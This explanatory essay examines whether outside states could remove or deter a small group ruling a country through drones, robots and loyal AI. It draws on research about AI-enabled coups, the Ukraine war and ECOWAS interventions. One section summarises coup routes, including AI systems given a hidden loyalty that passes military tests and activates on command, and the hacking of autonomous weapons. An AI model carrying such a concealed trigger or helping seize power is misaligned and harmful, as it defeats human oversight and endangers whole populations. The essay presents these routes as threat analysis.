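# Foreign military intervention and deterrence against a state ruled by a few people through automated forces

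## What would a state ruled by automated forces look like, and what could other states do to it?

Foreign military intervention means that one state uses armed force inside another, or threatens to, to change who governs there or what the government does. Deterrence is the effort to prevent such an attack by making it seem not worth the risk. Until now, both have involved governments that depended on large numbers of people, such as soldiers, police officers, tax collectors and engineers. Advanced AI might make it possible for one person, or a handful, to seize a country and hold it with automated forces, meaning drones, robots, sensors and software that fight or police with few or no human soldiers. Such a government is a "small regime" because it has few rulers, whatever the size of the country.

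As of December 2026, no state is ruled by a few people through automated forces. Any estimate of whether other states could remove such a regime, or whether its machines would deter them, has to rely on the machines that exist now and on what outside force has achieved against ordinary strongmen.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers have always needed other people to help police a country. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that a leader survives by keeping a "winning coalition" content, meaning the people whose support he cannot do without. In a dictatorship these include the people who do the coercing, and they expect pay, status and favours. Heather Roff applied this theory to autonomous weapons in a 2016 post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that such weapons, linked to systems that track people's movements and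 online activity, need none of these rewards. A ruler with enough of them would no longer have to fear his enforcers' discontent.

Roff herself raised the objection that rulers also need bureaucracies, which consist of people who want something in return. She granted this, but replied that every system of terror so far has relied on corruptible and fickle humans, so nobody has seen one that does not. Her reply is fair, but it only weakens the evidence against her view and adds none for it. A reader's comment under the post described a nearer-term version, in which riot-control robots still need remote operators. These robots would already ease the ruler's problem, because the operators would be fewer, would work in a small number of places and would leave digital records, so a few armed loyalists could manage many operators. This seems the more likely early form, and it would still leave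 outsiders with people to bribe or persuade and buildings to attack.

Soldiers also matter to a ruler because of what they expect of each other. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explained this in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Hardly any soldier wants to fight his own countrymen, so in a crisis most try to end up on the winning side. Coup plotters therefore mainly need to make their success look certain. They capture the radio station and announce that the old government has fallen, or they gather the senior officers, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. This is why very small forces have toppled governments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers in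 Ghana in 1981.

The same expectations can also work against whoever holds power. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it gave way to a more democratic one. This happened partly because soldiers belong to the society they are holding down and the country could not function without everyone else's cooperation. Robots built to obey one man would have no such ties to society, and AI workers might make other people's cooperation unnecessary. Davidson suggested to AXRP that control of 10% of the machines might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

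An outside state that threatens a ruler also makes use of these expectations, since soldiers who think he will lose have good reason to stand aside. The threat would not have this effect on machines that follow only his orders.

### Routes to an AI-enabled coup

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes a state using advanced AI in place of human supporters. Davidson and colleagues, writing in April 2025, assume AI well beyond what existed then. These systems would be better than the top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that can fully replace soldiers. Under these assumptions, they describe four ways military AI could enable a coup.

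- A head of state or commander has the army's AI systems designed to put his orders first, and then orders a coup. He might not need to hide this, since a commander-in-chief can present obedience to himself as the normal chain of command.
- Someone at an AI company, most plausibly its chief executive, gives the systems a secret loyalty, which survives the military's tests and takes effect on command.
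- A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else takes over some of the army's autonomous weapons and disables others.
- A group with exclusive access to very capable AI designs and builds its own robot force quickly and in secret.

Only the last of these works in a country whose army has not yet deployed autonomous weapons. The paper also describes a fifth path, in which AI improves the strategy and propaganda of an ordinary coup or of a president who is gradually dismantling the courts and legislature.

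The route affects what other states would face in the first weeks. A president who takes the first route starts with a whole working military and may keep his country's seat at the United Nations. A group that builds its own force in secret has only what it has managed to make, and the human army still exists, even though it has stood aside.

Davidson and colleagues do not analyse how foreign armies would respond to an AI-enabled coup or the regime that followed. Their report discusses foreign states as rivals whose competition speeds up the automation of armies, as possible planters of secret loyalties in AI systems, and as partners who could share oversight of AI before a coup happens. It also treats them as potential victims, warning that a coup in the country that leads in AI could let the coup's leaders take effective control of the rest of the world. A forum post introducing the report,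 *AI-enabled coups: a small group could use AI to seize power*, suggests that someone who wanted world domination might do best to start with a coup in the United States. The report does not separately discuss the more ordinary case of a coup in a country that has stronger rivals.

### What exists in December 2026

The nearest thing to automated ground forces is in Ukraine. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 supply, evacuation and combat missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Some of them now drive themselves. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reported such a mission in December. A few days earlier, Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, described a robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering.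 However, the troops had scanned the route in advance, and the crew, freed from driving, watched for mines and Russian drones.

Robots have also attacked without soldiers beside them. Near the town of Lyman, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian positions, and Russian drones defeated them. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, which attributes the account to the Russian side, says the robots' loads included automatic grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges for one-way attacks. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thought the defeat would not matter much, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of such machines and a later wave could succeed. That reasoning holds for a country with factories, allies and a large army behind its robots,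 but it would hold less well for a ruler whose factories were under attack.

People are involved with these machines at every stage. The armed robots belong to human units, and Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, interviewed the commander of one about tactics. People also take over when machines run out. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reported Ukraine's claims that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses are forcing Russia to put troops and armour back into supply runs. The Ukrainian General Staff's separate count is lower, at 3,213 since 2022. Unlike Russia, a small regime might not have troops to replace lost robots.

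Militaries have also begun using general-purpose AI in operations, again to support people. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly played a part in the 2026 American raid on Venezuela's ruler, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in Iran, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Armed drones, armed ground robots and AI that helps commanders plan all exist, but no army can supply, repair, rearm and direct itself without people.

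### What other states could do, and what might stop them

Other states could use or threaten force against such a regime in three ways. They could invade, defeat its machines and occupy the country long enough for another government to take over. They could strike or raid particular targets and then leave. These targets might include the ruler himself (a leadership strike) or a data centre that runs the regime's AI. Or they could coerce the ruler, using threats or limited force to make him do something such as leave office, as neighbouring states did in 2017 with the Gambia's president, who had lost an election.

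An invader needs enough force to occupy the country. A raider needs good intelligence and a target whose loss would cripple the regime. Coercion takes the least force when it works, but it leaves the decision to the ruler, who must believe both that the threat is real and that he will be safer if he gives in.

The regime would try to deter all three, and could do so by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. A heavy bicycle lock deters a thief who expects someone to come along before he can saw through it. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening painful retaliation, even if the attack would succeed. Parking fines deter drivers who could easily leave a car on the pavement, because the ticket costs more than the space is worth.

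An example with invented numbers shows the difference between denial and punishment. Suppose that removing the regime is worth 100 units to an outside state, that an attempt would bring losses of 30, and that it has an 80% chance of success. The expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50, so the state attacks. Denial lowers the chance of success. If the regime's defences cut it to 20%, the expected gain becomes 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10, and the state does not attack. Punishment leaves the chance of success at 80% but adds the risk of retaliation. If the outside state sees a 60% chance of retaliation that would do 100 units of damage, it must subtract another 60, and the expected gain is again −10. Real governments do not calculate so neatly, but the example shows how each kind of deterrence can fail. Denial fails if the defences are worse than they look, and punishment fails if the attacker can destroy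 the means of retaliation first or doubts that the ruler would dare to use them.

How AI will shift these quantities is an open question. In their OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) list denial, punishment and coercion among the things AI may change by altering the balance between attack and defence. None of the senior national security leaders they interviewed felt able to predict the outcome.

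### An invented state, and the facts that decide its fate

The example from here on is an invented state, with round numbers for convenience. One ruler governs its ten million people with the help of ten aides. He has 100,000 armed drones, or one for every hundred inhabitants, and 5,000 ground robots, or one for every two thousand. The AI that coordinates them runs at one main computing site, with two more in reserve. A neighbouring state has an ordinary army of human soldiers, and a more distant power has better AI than the ruler does.

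The ground force is modest by the standards of the war in Ukraine. Each of the 5,000 robots would have to go out five times a month to match Ukraine's 25,000 missions in August. Russia lost roughly 370 robots a month in 2026, by Ukraine's higher count. If the regime lost them at that rate and could not replace them, it would run out in a little over a year. The drones are the more serious obstacle, at least for the neighbour, whose soldiers would have to advance under them.

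Other states' options depend heavily on who is ahead in AI. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. At that pace, a distant power two years ahead of the example state would have a lead worth twenty years of ordinary research. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that AI itself would make about three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automatic. If progress is anywhere near this fast, a modest lead could decide whether the regime's defences work at all. But Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. A small regime may have an advantage here, because a ruler with ten aides has no reluctant generals to persuade. If the coup happens in the country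 that leads in AI, the regime would also have the technical lead over every outside state.

What an outside state can do also depends on when it acts. In the first days after a coup, officials and soldiers from the old order are still at their posts and may not have decided whom to support, and the two reserve computing sites may not have been built yet. Later the ruler can stockpile drones, bury his cables and replace the people who helped him. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to replace even close allies. An outside state that waits a year may therefore face a harder target than one that acts within a week, though it will also know more about what it is attacking.

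The regime's remaining need for people is the easiest of its three weaknesses to underrate. Even if one technician could maintain a hundred machines, the example state's 105,000 drones and robots would need 1,050 technicians, almost a hundred for each member of the ruling circle. The state would also need people to run power stations, unload ships and grow food. Any of these workers could strike, flee, sabotage the machines or tell a foreign intelligence service where the ruler sleeps. Earlier rulers guarded against their own armies by coup-proofing, which means arranging their forces so that no part could overthrow them. This ruler would need a similar safeguard against technicians. If AI and robots took over the repair work as well, this weakness would disappear, and outside states could act only against the machines, the computing sites and the eleven members of the ruling circle.

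## When has outside force undone a seizure of power?

Foreign armies seldom undo a coup. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, and roughly 20 more have succeeded since. In The Global Observatory's *A New African Model of Coercion?* (2017), Paul Williams, who studies African peace operations, looked for precedents and named two elected presidents whom foreign forces had returned to office after a coup: Jean-Bertrand Aristide of Haiti in 1994 and Ahmad Tejan Kabbah of Sierra Leone in 1998. Williams did not try to list every case, but even if he missed eight, foreign forces would have reversed only about 4% of the nearly 250 successful coups.

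This rate leaves out coups that foreign troops crush within a week, because Powell and Thyne call a coup successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. French troops crushed one such coup in Gabon in 1964. Senegalese troops defeated rebels in the Gambia in 1981 after President Dawda Jawara asked for help, as The Strategy Bridge's *West Africa's Decisive Intervention* recounts. The rate is also low because outside states seldom intervene, so it is a poor measure of their chances when they do.

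Better evidence on those chances comes from the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a bloc founded in 1975 to integrate its members' economies. *More Stick and Less Carrot* (Niyo, 2025) describes how it has been sending troops into member countries since Liberia's civil war in 1990. Three of its more recent decisions had very different results. In 2017 its troops entered the Gambia, and the ruler left almost without a fight. In 2023 it threatened to invade Niger but did not. In Benin in 2025, Nigerian jets struck the plotters within hours.

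### The Gambia, December 2016 to January 2017

Yahya Jammeh took power in the Gambia in a 1994 coup and once said he would rule the country for a billion years. On 1 December 2016 he lost an election to Adama Barrow, who won 43.3% of the vote to his 39.6%, and he conceded on television the next day. On 9 December he withdrew the concession, citing irregularities, and four days later soldiers occupied the electoral commission's offices. Hartmann (2017) notes in *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia* that many observers attributed the reversal to a threat of prosecution. Two days before Jammeh withdrew the concession, a leading figure in Barrow's coalition had said in the *Guardian* that the new government would stop Jammeh from leaving the country and prosecute him within a year.

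ECOWAS first sent four presidents to reason with Jammeh, without success. At a summit on 17 December, its leaders promised to take all necessary measures to enforce the election result, and put troops on alert. The African Union announced on 13 January that it would stop recognising Jammeh as president on the 19th, when his term ended. On 17 January, ECOWAS gave him an ultimatum to leave office on time or face the consequences. Jammeh declared a state of emergency that day, and parliament tried to extend his term by three months. *Subregional, Multilateral Action Helps Prevent Atrocities in the Gambia* (Streitfeld-Hall, 2017) reports that he had also warned that an intervention would be a "declaration of war".

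ECOWAS assigned 7,000 troops from Senegal, Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Togo to the operation, with tanks and warplanes, and Nigerian forces helped to blockade the coast. This was easy because Senegal surrounds the Gambia on every side except the sea. Estimates of the Gambian army ranged from 800 to 2,500 soldiers, according to Gulf Times' *Gambia army chief abandons Jammeh*, so the intervention force was roughly three to nine times as large. The Global Observatory reports that ECOWAS worried less about the army than about Jammeh's presidential guard, mercenaries and other armed groups, because outsiders knew so little about them.

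On the afternoon of 19 January Barrow, who had fled to Senegal in fear for his life, was sworn in as president at the Gambian embassy in Dakar. About two hours later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2337, which endorsed the decision of ECOWAS and the African Union to recognise him. Troops entered the Gambia from the southeast, southwest and north. That night ECOWAS halted them so that regional leaders could try once more to persuade Jammeh to step down (Cocks and Farge, 2017, *West African military halt Gambia operation, issue Jammeh deadline*). Jammeh missed more than one deadline before flying into exile on 21 January.

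The Gambian army and the ECOWAS force never fought each other. The Strategy Bridge slightly overstates this when it praises the operation as a victory won without firing a shot. Hartmann mentions sporadic fighting between Senegalese troops and rebels from Casamance, the part of Senegal south of the Gambia, some of whom Jammeh had long supported. About 45,000 people fled to Senegal in the first three weeks of January.

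In their *Joint Declaration* on Jammeh's departure, ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations promised to work with Barrow's government to protect Jammeh's safety, lawful property and right to return. ECOWAS also agreed to halt its military operations. But Senegal's foreign minister said that Jammeh's own team had drafted the text, that nobody had signed it and that regional leaders had not agreed to immunity, according to CNBC Africa's *No immunity deal agreed for Gambia's Jammeh*. Jammeh left anyway, taking most of his belongings to Equatorial Guinea, where Hartmann expected him to be safe from prosecution.

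### How the Gambian army came to stand aside

Jammeh had spent 22 years making his soldiers dependent on him. Maggie Dwyer, who studies African militaries, wrote during the crisis in African Arguments' *Gambia* that he promoted men for faithfulness rather than training or experience, demoted or jailed those he doubted, and kept informants in the ranks. Members of his own small ethnic group, the Jola, held a disproportionate share of the senior posts. According to long-standing rumours, he also recruited rebels from Casamance, who would have cared less about what Gambians wanted. Dwyer (2023) later argued in *The Role of Unpredictability in Maintaining Control of the Security Forces* that he relied most on keeping everyone uncertain.

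This coup-proofing only partly worked. Jammeh survived at least eight coup plots and attempts, which suggests that some of his soldiers wanted him gone. In December 2016, Dwyer wrote that it was hard to tell where individual soldiers stood, and that mass protests or a foreign intervention would be the real test.

The army's chief, General Ousman Badjie, changed sides repeatedly over the next few weeks. He had congratulated Barrow and offered his allegiance when Jammeh conceded, then returned to Jammeh when Jammeh changed his mind. DW's *Gambia army chief backs controversial president* (2017) reported that on 4 January he promised Jammeh the army's "unflinching loyalty" in a pro-government newspaper. Two weeks later, with foreign troops massing at the border, he told people in a tourist district that he would not involve his men in a "stupid fight". Africanews' *We are not going to involve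 ourselves in any fight* (2017) reported that he posed for selfies there. On the 19th reporters saw him smiling in a crowd celebrating Barrow's inauguration, and on the 20th he offered to make the arriving troops tea and recognised Barrow as his commander-in-chief.

Badjie sided with whoever looked likely to win, and took no side for a day or two while the outcome was in doubt. This is close to what Naunihal Singh's account of coups would predict.

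Badjie said on 18 January that he would not fight, a day before Barrow and the Security Council each gave soldiers a lawful reason to abandon Jammeh. Barrow used his inauguration speech to order soldiers to stay in their barracks, and said he would treat those who disobeyed as rebels. The UN Security Council's *Security Endorses Recognition by African Union, Regional States, of Adama Barrow* (2017) contains the full text in which the Council told the Gambian forces that they had a duty to place themselves at the disposal of the elected authorities. These statements may have helped move Badjie from neutrality to open support for Barrow, but the troops at the border, and perhaps the approaching end of Jammeh's term, better explain his first refusal.

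Some of Badjie's subordinates seem to have refused before he did, or at greater risk. According to Sillah's *Saul Badjie laid war plans during impasse*, a captain trained in explosives later told the country's truth commission that a general loyal to Jammeh (a different Badjie) had ordered him to plant explosives during the crisis, and that he had not done it. The Point's *Navy officer escapes arrest after refusing to fight Ecowas troops* (2017) reports that a naval lieutenant said he rejected an order to fight the ECOWAS force and fled to Senegal with his family before soldiers came to arrest him. Both men spoke after Jammeh had lost, when such stories made them look good, and the captain was also apologising for his part in torture. If their accounts are accurate, though, some commanders intended to fight but could not find people to do it.

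Fair Observer's *Gambian Security Forces Take a Gamble* (2017) says that the commanders of two infantry battalions pulled their men off the streets when Jammeh's term ended and joined the ECOWAS force, and that this frightened him into reopening talks. The article is an opinion piece that relies partly on a former captain's Facebook post, so its claim about Jammeh's motives is weak. The defections are more believable, because it also reports that Badjie accused the two commanders of desertion.

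The army did not fight Jammeh either. Bah's *Army explains refusal to intervene during impasse* reports that the army's spokesman later said fighting him would have been chaotic and that the army saw the crisis as a political problem for negotiators.

Jammeh stayed for three more days after Badjie first refused to fight. He dissolved his cabinet, half of which had already resigned, and heavily fortified his estate near the Senegalese border. He left only when he had lost the army, foreign troops were inside the country and he had an offer of a comfortable exile. The army's refusal did not decide who would have won a war, since 7,000 ECOWAS soldiers with air support would very probably have beaten 2,500 Gambian soldiers without it. ECOWAS had also sent its troops to the border before Badjie stood aside, so his refusal did not persuade it to act.

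The refusal mainly made the operation easy. If Jammeh had owned as many machines per inhabitant as the ruler of the example state, he would have had nearly 20,000 drones and almost 1,000 robots in a country of just under two million people. They would have kept fighting for him even when he was losing. The ECOWAS force would have had to destroy them or find a way to switch them off, and its governments would have known this when they decided whether to intervene.

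The explosives captain's story suggests that even when drones drop the mines, some people might still refuse orders, as long as people are needed to fuse the mines and charge the batteries. A foreign ultimatum might give the example state's thousand or so technicians second thoughts like Badjie's. But they would be easier to watch than an army, and if they stopped work, the machines already in the air would keep flying until their batteries ran out.

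### Niger, Benin and Sierra Leone

On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard of Niger detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. The West African bloc ECOWAS gave the plotters a week to restore him and said it might otherwise use force. It later announced that it was activating its standby force, but it never sent the troops in.

Within about ten days of the coup in Niger, ECOWAS had several reasons to be cautious about intervening. On the second day, the army's command sided with the guard, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. Soldiers were again trying to end up on the winning side, but this time that was the junta. Niger is also more than a hundred times the size of the Gambia and had an army of over 25,000. Mali and Burkina Faso, both also under military rule, declared that they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on them. In Nigeria, which would have supplied most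 of the troops, the Senate urged the president to find a political solution.

Foreign forces helped Benin's government defeat an attempted coup on 7 December 2025. Soldiers took over the state television station in the morning and announced that they had removed President Patrice Talon, but they had not captured him. Loyal troops, including the republican guard, defended his residence and retook the station. The plotters regrouped at a military camp, and Nigerian jets struck them that day at the government's request. ECOWAS then ordered troops from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone to deploy, and France helped with surveillance and logistics. By evening, Talon had said on television that the situation was under control.

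Foreign force helped end this coup, but it is less clear that it was decisive. Before the air strikes, Benin's interior minister had already announced that the army had foiled the plot. The strikes probably shortened the fighting and discouraged undecided units from joining the plotters. If the whole army had backed the coup, as it did in Niger, a few jets would have had no one on the ground to support.

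Reversing a coup can be deadly when the soldiers do fight, as it was in Sierra Leone. Officers led by Major Johnny Paul Koroma overthrew President Kabbah in May 1997 and invited the country's main rebel movement to join them. In February 1998 a mostly Nigerian ECOWAS force fought its way into the capital, Freetown, and Kabbah returned in March. The coup's soldiers and the rebels withdrew to the countryside. They stormed back into Freetown in January 1999, and thousands of people died before the Nigerians pushed them out again.

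### Why the bloc acted in some cases and not in others

Several explanations are possible, and most of them fit the three recent cases about equally well.

| | The Gambia 2017 | Niger 2023 | Benin 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force facing the outside states | Army of 800 to 2,500 | Army of over 25,000 | One faction of the army |
| Time until foreign force arrived | About six weeks | It never arrived | Hours |
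| Soldiers inside the country | Stood aside | Backed the coup | Mostly fought the plotters |
| Who asked for help | A president in exile | A captive president | A president still in office |
| Foreign friends of the plotters | None | Mali and Burkina Faso | None that offered to fight |
| ECOWAS members | United | Divided | Largely united |

Relative size matters. Hartmann shows this by comparing the Gambia with Côte d'Ivoire, where Laurent Gbagbo refused to leave after losing the 2010 election. ECOWAS threatened Gbagbo with force too, but his army was well trained, had militias behind it and had spent a decade in and out of conflict, and Nigeria did not want to risk its soldiers. French and UN forces did most of the eventual fighting. Size doesn't explain everything, though, since Nigeria took on a difficult enemy in Sierra Leone.

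An intervention can succeed without being fast. Troops entered the Gambia nearly six weeks after Jammeh changed his mind, and Kabbah was out of power for ten months before he returned. Delay did little harm in the Gambia because the constitution fixed a date on which Jammeh would stop being president, so his legal position got worse as he waited. The Nigerien junta faced no such date and used its week's notice to find allies. Speed did matter in Benin, because there were still loyal soldiers to help.

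Barrow, Bazoum and Talon all asked for help, so a request from a legitimate government cannot explain the difference. A bloc like ECOWAS may need such a request before it acts, but Bazoum's case shows that a request is not enough.

The remaining factors are the soldiers inside the country, the plotters' friends abroad and the unity of the neighbours. All three were favourable in the Gambia and Benin and unfavourable in Niger, so we can't tell from these cases which mattered most. Côte d'Ivoire offers some evidence that foreign friends matter. Gbagbo had allies in Angola and South Africa and good relations with Ghana's ruling party, and Ghana was the first ECOWAS member to say that it would stay out. Jammeh had no foreign allies, and he had embarrassed his fellow presidents for years, including by claiming to cure HIV with herbs.

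Whether neighbouring states unite against a seizure of power depends partly on who governs them. By Hartmann's count, the ECOWAS heads of state other than Jammeh had been in office for an average of 5.7 years at the start of 2017, compared with 19.5 years in the equivalent Central African bloc. Few of the West African leaders would have been hypocrites in telling Jammeh to accept an election result. Hartmann concluded that other parts of Africa were unlikely to copy the intervention, and by 2023 soldiers ruled four of the fifteen ECOWAS members themselves. An automated regime might likewise have little to fear from neighbours run by similar regimes.

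Unlike all of these cases, the example state would have no army whose loyalty was in doubt once the old army had gone. Until then, an outside state could support any units that resisted, as Nigeria did in Benin. Once the ruler had disarmed those units, the outside state would face a situation more like Sierra Leone, with an enemy that would fight and no large body of local soldiers to help. Machines could not hide in the countryside and recruit, as Koroma's men did, so the fighting might end once the machines were gone.

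ECOWAS itself would be of limited help. Its standby force consists of units that member states pledge but keep at home until their leaders call for them. This worked well in 2017, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Lessons from Gambia on Effective Regional Security Cooperation*, because the members trained together regularly and the countries that sent troops paid for them without waiting for foreign donors. But when Benin called for help in December 2025, the first aircraft came from Nigeria under Nigeria's own authority, and ECOWAS ordered a deployment afterwards. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had left ECOWAS that January, so it could no longer draw on their armies. In late 2026, any fast operation would still depend mainly on what Nigeria and one or two other members chose to send.

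### Who can ask for help?

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The recognised exceptions are self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. A regional organisation such as ECOWAS also needs the Council's authorisation to take enforcement action. Many lawyers hold that the ban does not apply to intervention by invitation, in which a country's government agrees to the presence of foreign troops, because those troops are not being used against that state.

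ECOWAS needed this route in the Gambia because the UN Security Council had not authorised force. Resolution 2337 supported the bloc's efforts to enforce the election result "by political means first", although the Africa Center for Strategic Studies says the Council did authorise force. Nussberger's *The Post-Election Crisis in The Gambia* (2017) reports that an earlier draft backed the use of all necessary means, and that its sponsors apparently softened it to meet Russian objections. According to the Council's record, *Peace consolidation in West Africa* (2017), Uruguay's ambassador said that force required express prior authorisation and that the resolution contained none, and Bolivia's ambassador agreed.

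So a great deal rested on Barrow's consent. In his inauguration speech he appealed to ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN for support, which is a rather vague way to request an invasion. There was also the question of whether he was entitled to make the request. The traditional test is effective control, under which the government is whoever actually runs the country. Barrow ran nothing outside an embassy. A newer test asks who has the legitimate claim, and there he was much stronger, having won an election that Jammeh himself had at first accepted. The Global Observatory found no earlier case in which foreign forces had installed an elected president who had never governed. (Aristide and Kabbah had both held office before their coups.)

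Nussberger thinks the intervention was arguably lawful if Barrow had invited it, because Jammeh's control was also slipping and the Council had in effect settled the facts by recognising Barrow without ruling out force. The British and Russian deputy ambassadors had both said that Barrow could ask for military help. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, also judged the deployment most likely lawful because Barrow had approved it.

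The threats that came before it are harder to defend. Barrow could not invite an intervention until he became president on 19 January, but ECOWAS had been threatening force since 17 December. Brunner argues that a state may threaten force if it adds that it will act only with a valid legal basis, and finds that most of the threats against Jammeh did not meet this condition. The threats nevertheless did much to force him out, and the Security Council welcomed the decisions that contained them.

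Bazoum's case was harder still because he appealed for help from captivity, after his own guards had taken control of the country. Under the traditional test he no longer had any authority to consent, although the Security Council was still calling his government legitimate two days after the coup. Niyo considers whether Niger had consented in advance by ratifying a 1999 ECOWAS protocol that allows military intervention after an unconstitutional change of government. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent is enough without a fresh request, and about who can withdraw it. If the junta counted as the government, it could withdraw consent that was meant to protect the country from coups. Niyo suggests limiting the right to withdraw in such cases, at least temporarily, which seems sensible but is not settled law.

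An AI-enabled coup could leave outside states with an even weaker basis for acting. If the plotters held the president captive, they could force him to withdraw his appeal, or use AI to fake a video of him doing so. If they killed him, the next person in the constitutional line might still be able to act from abroad. Barrow's inauguration is a useful precedent, because the president of the Gambian bar association administered the oath in a foreign capital and other governments accepted the result. A vice-president or speaker of parliament who reached an embassy could try to be sworn in the same way. Countries that feared this kind of coup could prepare by keeping someone in the line of succession abroad at all times, and by agreeing with their allies beforehand on how that person would prove who they were.

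If the plotters killed or captured everyone in the line of succession, outside states would need to find a legal basis for intervening in an earlier treaty or a Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members can veto. A powerful state might decide to act without a legal basis. The lack of one would matter more to a coalition of smaller states, because it would give already reluctant members a respectable reason not to take part.

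The law helps least against a ruler who was already the lawful head of state when he handed the army to machines. He would control the territory, and if he had cancelled the next election, nobody else could claim to have won it. He could also use the doctrine of intervention by invitation himself, by inviting a foreign patron to station troops in the country and help defend him.

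## Would rival states have reason enough to attack?

Most governments don't try to reverse coups in other countries, because doing so usually isn't worth it to them. A ruler who governed through machines would give them the usual reasons to act and another that ordinary juntas seldom do, because his power might grow very quickly.

### What outside states would gain and lose

Neighbouring states would feel the effects first, as people fled to them. In January 2017, 45,000 people fled the Gambia, more than 2% of its population. The same share of the example state's ten million people would be more than 200,000. A ruler who depends on workers and taxpayers wants most of them to stay, but one whose machines did the work could expel anyone he distrusted. He could also use drones to close the border, so he might offer to hold people back in exchange for recognition.

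Neighbouring leaders would also worry about imitation. A coup that relied on one popular colonel is hard to repeat elsewhere, but software is easy to copy, and the ruler could sell the drones, surveillance and loyal AI as a package. Some leaders would fear that their own generals might buy it, while others might want it for themselves.

The wish to restore a lawful government seems to be a weak motive by itself, since it brought no army to Niger in 2023.

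A government that dealt with the new ruler instead of attacking him could benefit. He would control the country's mines, ports and airspace and would need foreign recognition, and with no parliament to consult, he could quickly sign a generous agreement. A foreign patron would also make him more dangerous to attack, as Mali and Burkina Faso did for Niger's junta. A great power could do more by stationing a few hundred troops at the main computing site, since anyone who bombed it would risk killing them. If the patron also supplied the ruler's chips and software, it would have leverage over him that his own army no longer had.

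Even if every neighbour wants the ruler gone, each would prefer that somebody else removed him. In the earlier example, removal is worth 100 units, an attempt brings losses of 30 and the chance of success is 80%. If four neighbours share the benefit equally, one acting alone expects 0.8 × 25 − 30 = −10, so it does not attack. If all four attack and split the losses, each expects 20 − 7.5 = 12.5. But a neighbour that stays out while the other three attack expects 20, so all four have a reason to wait.

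Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described this problem in 1966 in their economic theory of alliances, and predicted that the largest member would tend to pay a disproportionate share. West Africa fits the prediction well. Nigeria led the intervention in Benin, and when it held back over Niger, no other member offered to take its place. So an operation may depend on whether one government has enough at stake to pay for most of it. Fewer soldiers might die if states sent robots, but each state would still prefer that another state send them.

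### Attacking now because later will be worse

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so in principle there should always be a settlement both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Each side knows things about its own strength that it has an incentive to hide or exaggerate, and neither can be sure the other will keep an agreement, because no higher authority enforces it.

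A preventive war is one begun now because the opponent is expected to be stronger later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced such wars to large, rapid shifts in power, which make agreements hard to keep. A state that is strong today will hold back only if its rising opponent promises it at least as much as it could win by force. Once the opponent has grown strong, it will want to break that promise. Both sides can foresee this, so the state that is strong today has little reason to trust the promise, even if the opponent means it now.

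A simple model shows how large a shift in power must be to give an outside state reason to attack now rather than later. The outside state and the ruler compete for a prize, such as control of the country's foreign policy, that is worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner keeps the prize from then on. The outside state wins with probability p if it attacks in the first period and p − d if it waits until the second, and fighting reduces its payoff by c in either period.

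Attacking at once is worth 2p − c, because a victory brings the prize twice. If the state waits, the most the ruler can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period he is stronger, and he will concede only what the state could expect from fighting him then, which is p − d − c. The state therefore attacks at once if

2p − c > 1 + (p − d − c), which simplifies to p + d > 1.

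Suppose p is 0.8 and c is 0.2, so attacking now is worth 1.4. If waiting would cut the chance of victory by 0.3, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, and the state attacks. If waiting would cut that chance by only 0.1, peace is worth up to 1.5, and the two sides can reach a deal.

The war in the first example is wasteful for both the state and the ruler. If fighting also reduces the ruler's payoff by 0.2, he expects only 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 from it. He could instead concede the whole prize in the first period and half of it in the second, which would leave the state with 1.5 and him with 0.5. But in the second period he would need to concede only 0.3, so the state has no reason to believe he would concede 0.5.

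The cost of fighting drops out of the condition because a higher cost also reduces the concessions the state could win later by threatening war. This holds only if the state would still be willing to fight later. If its chances fell so far that fighting was no longer worth the cost, the ruler would concede nothing, and the state would attack now only if 2p − c were greater than 1. With c at 0.2, it would need a better than 60% chance of winning today. With worse odds, the state stays at peace in this model, however strong the ruler is about to become.

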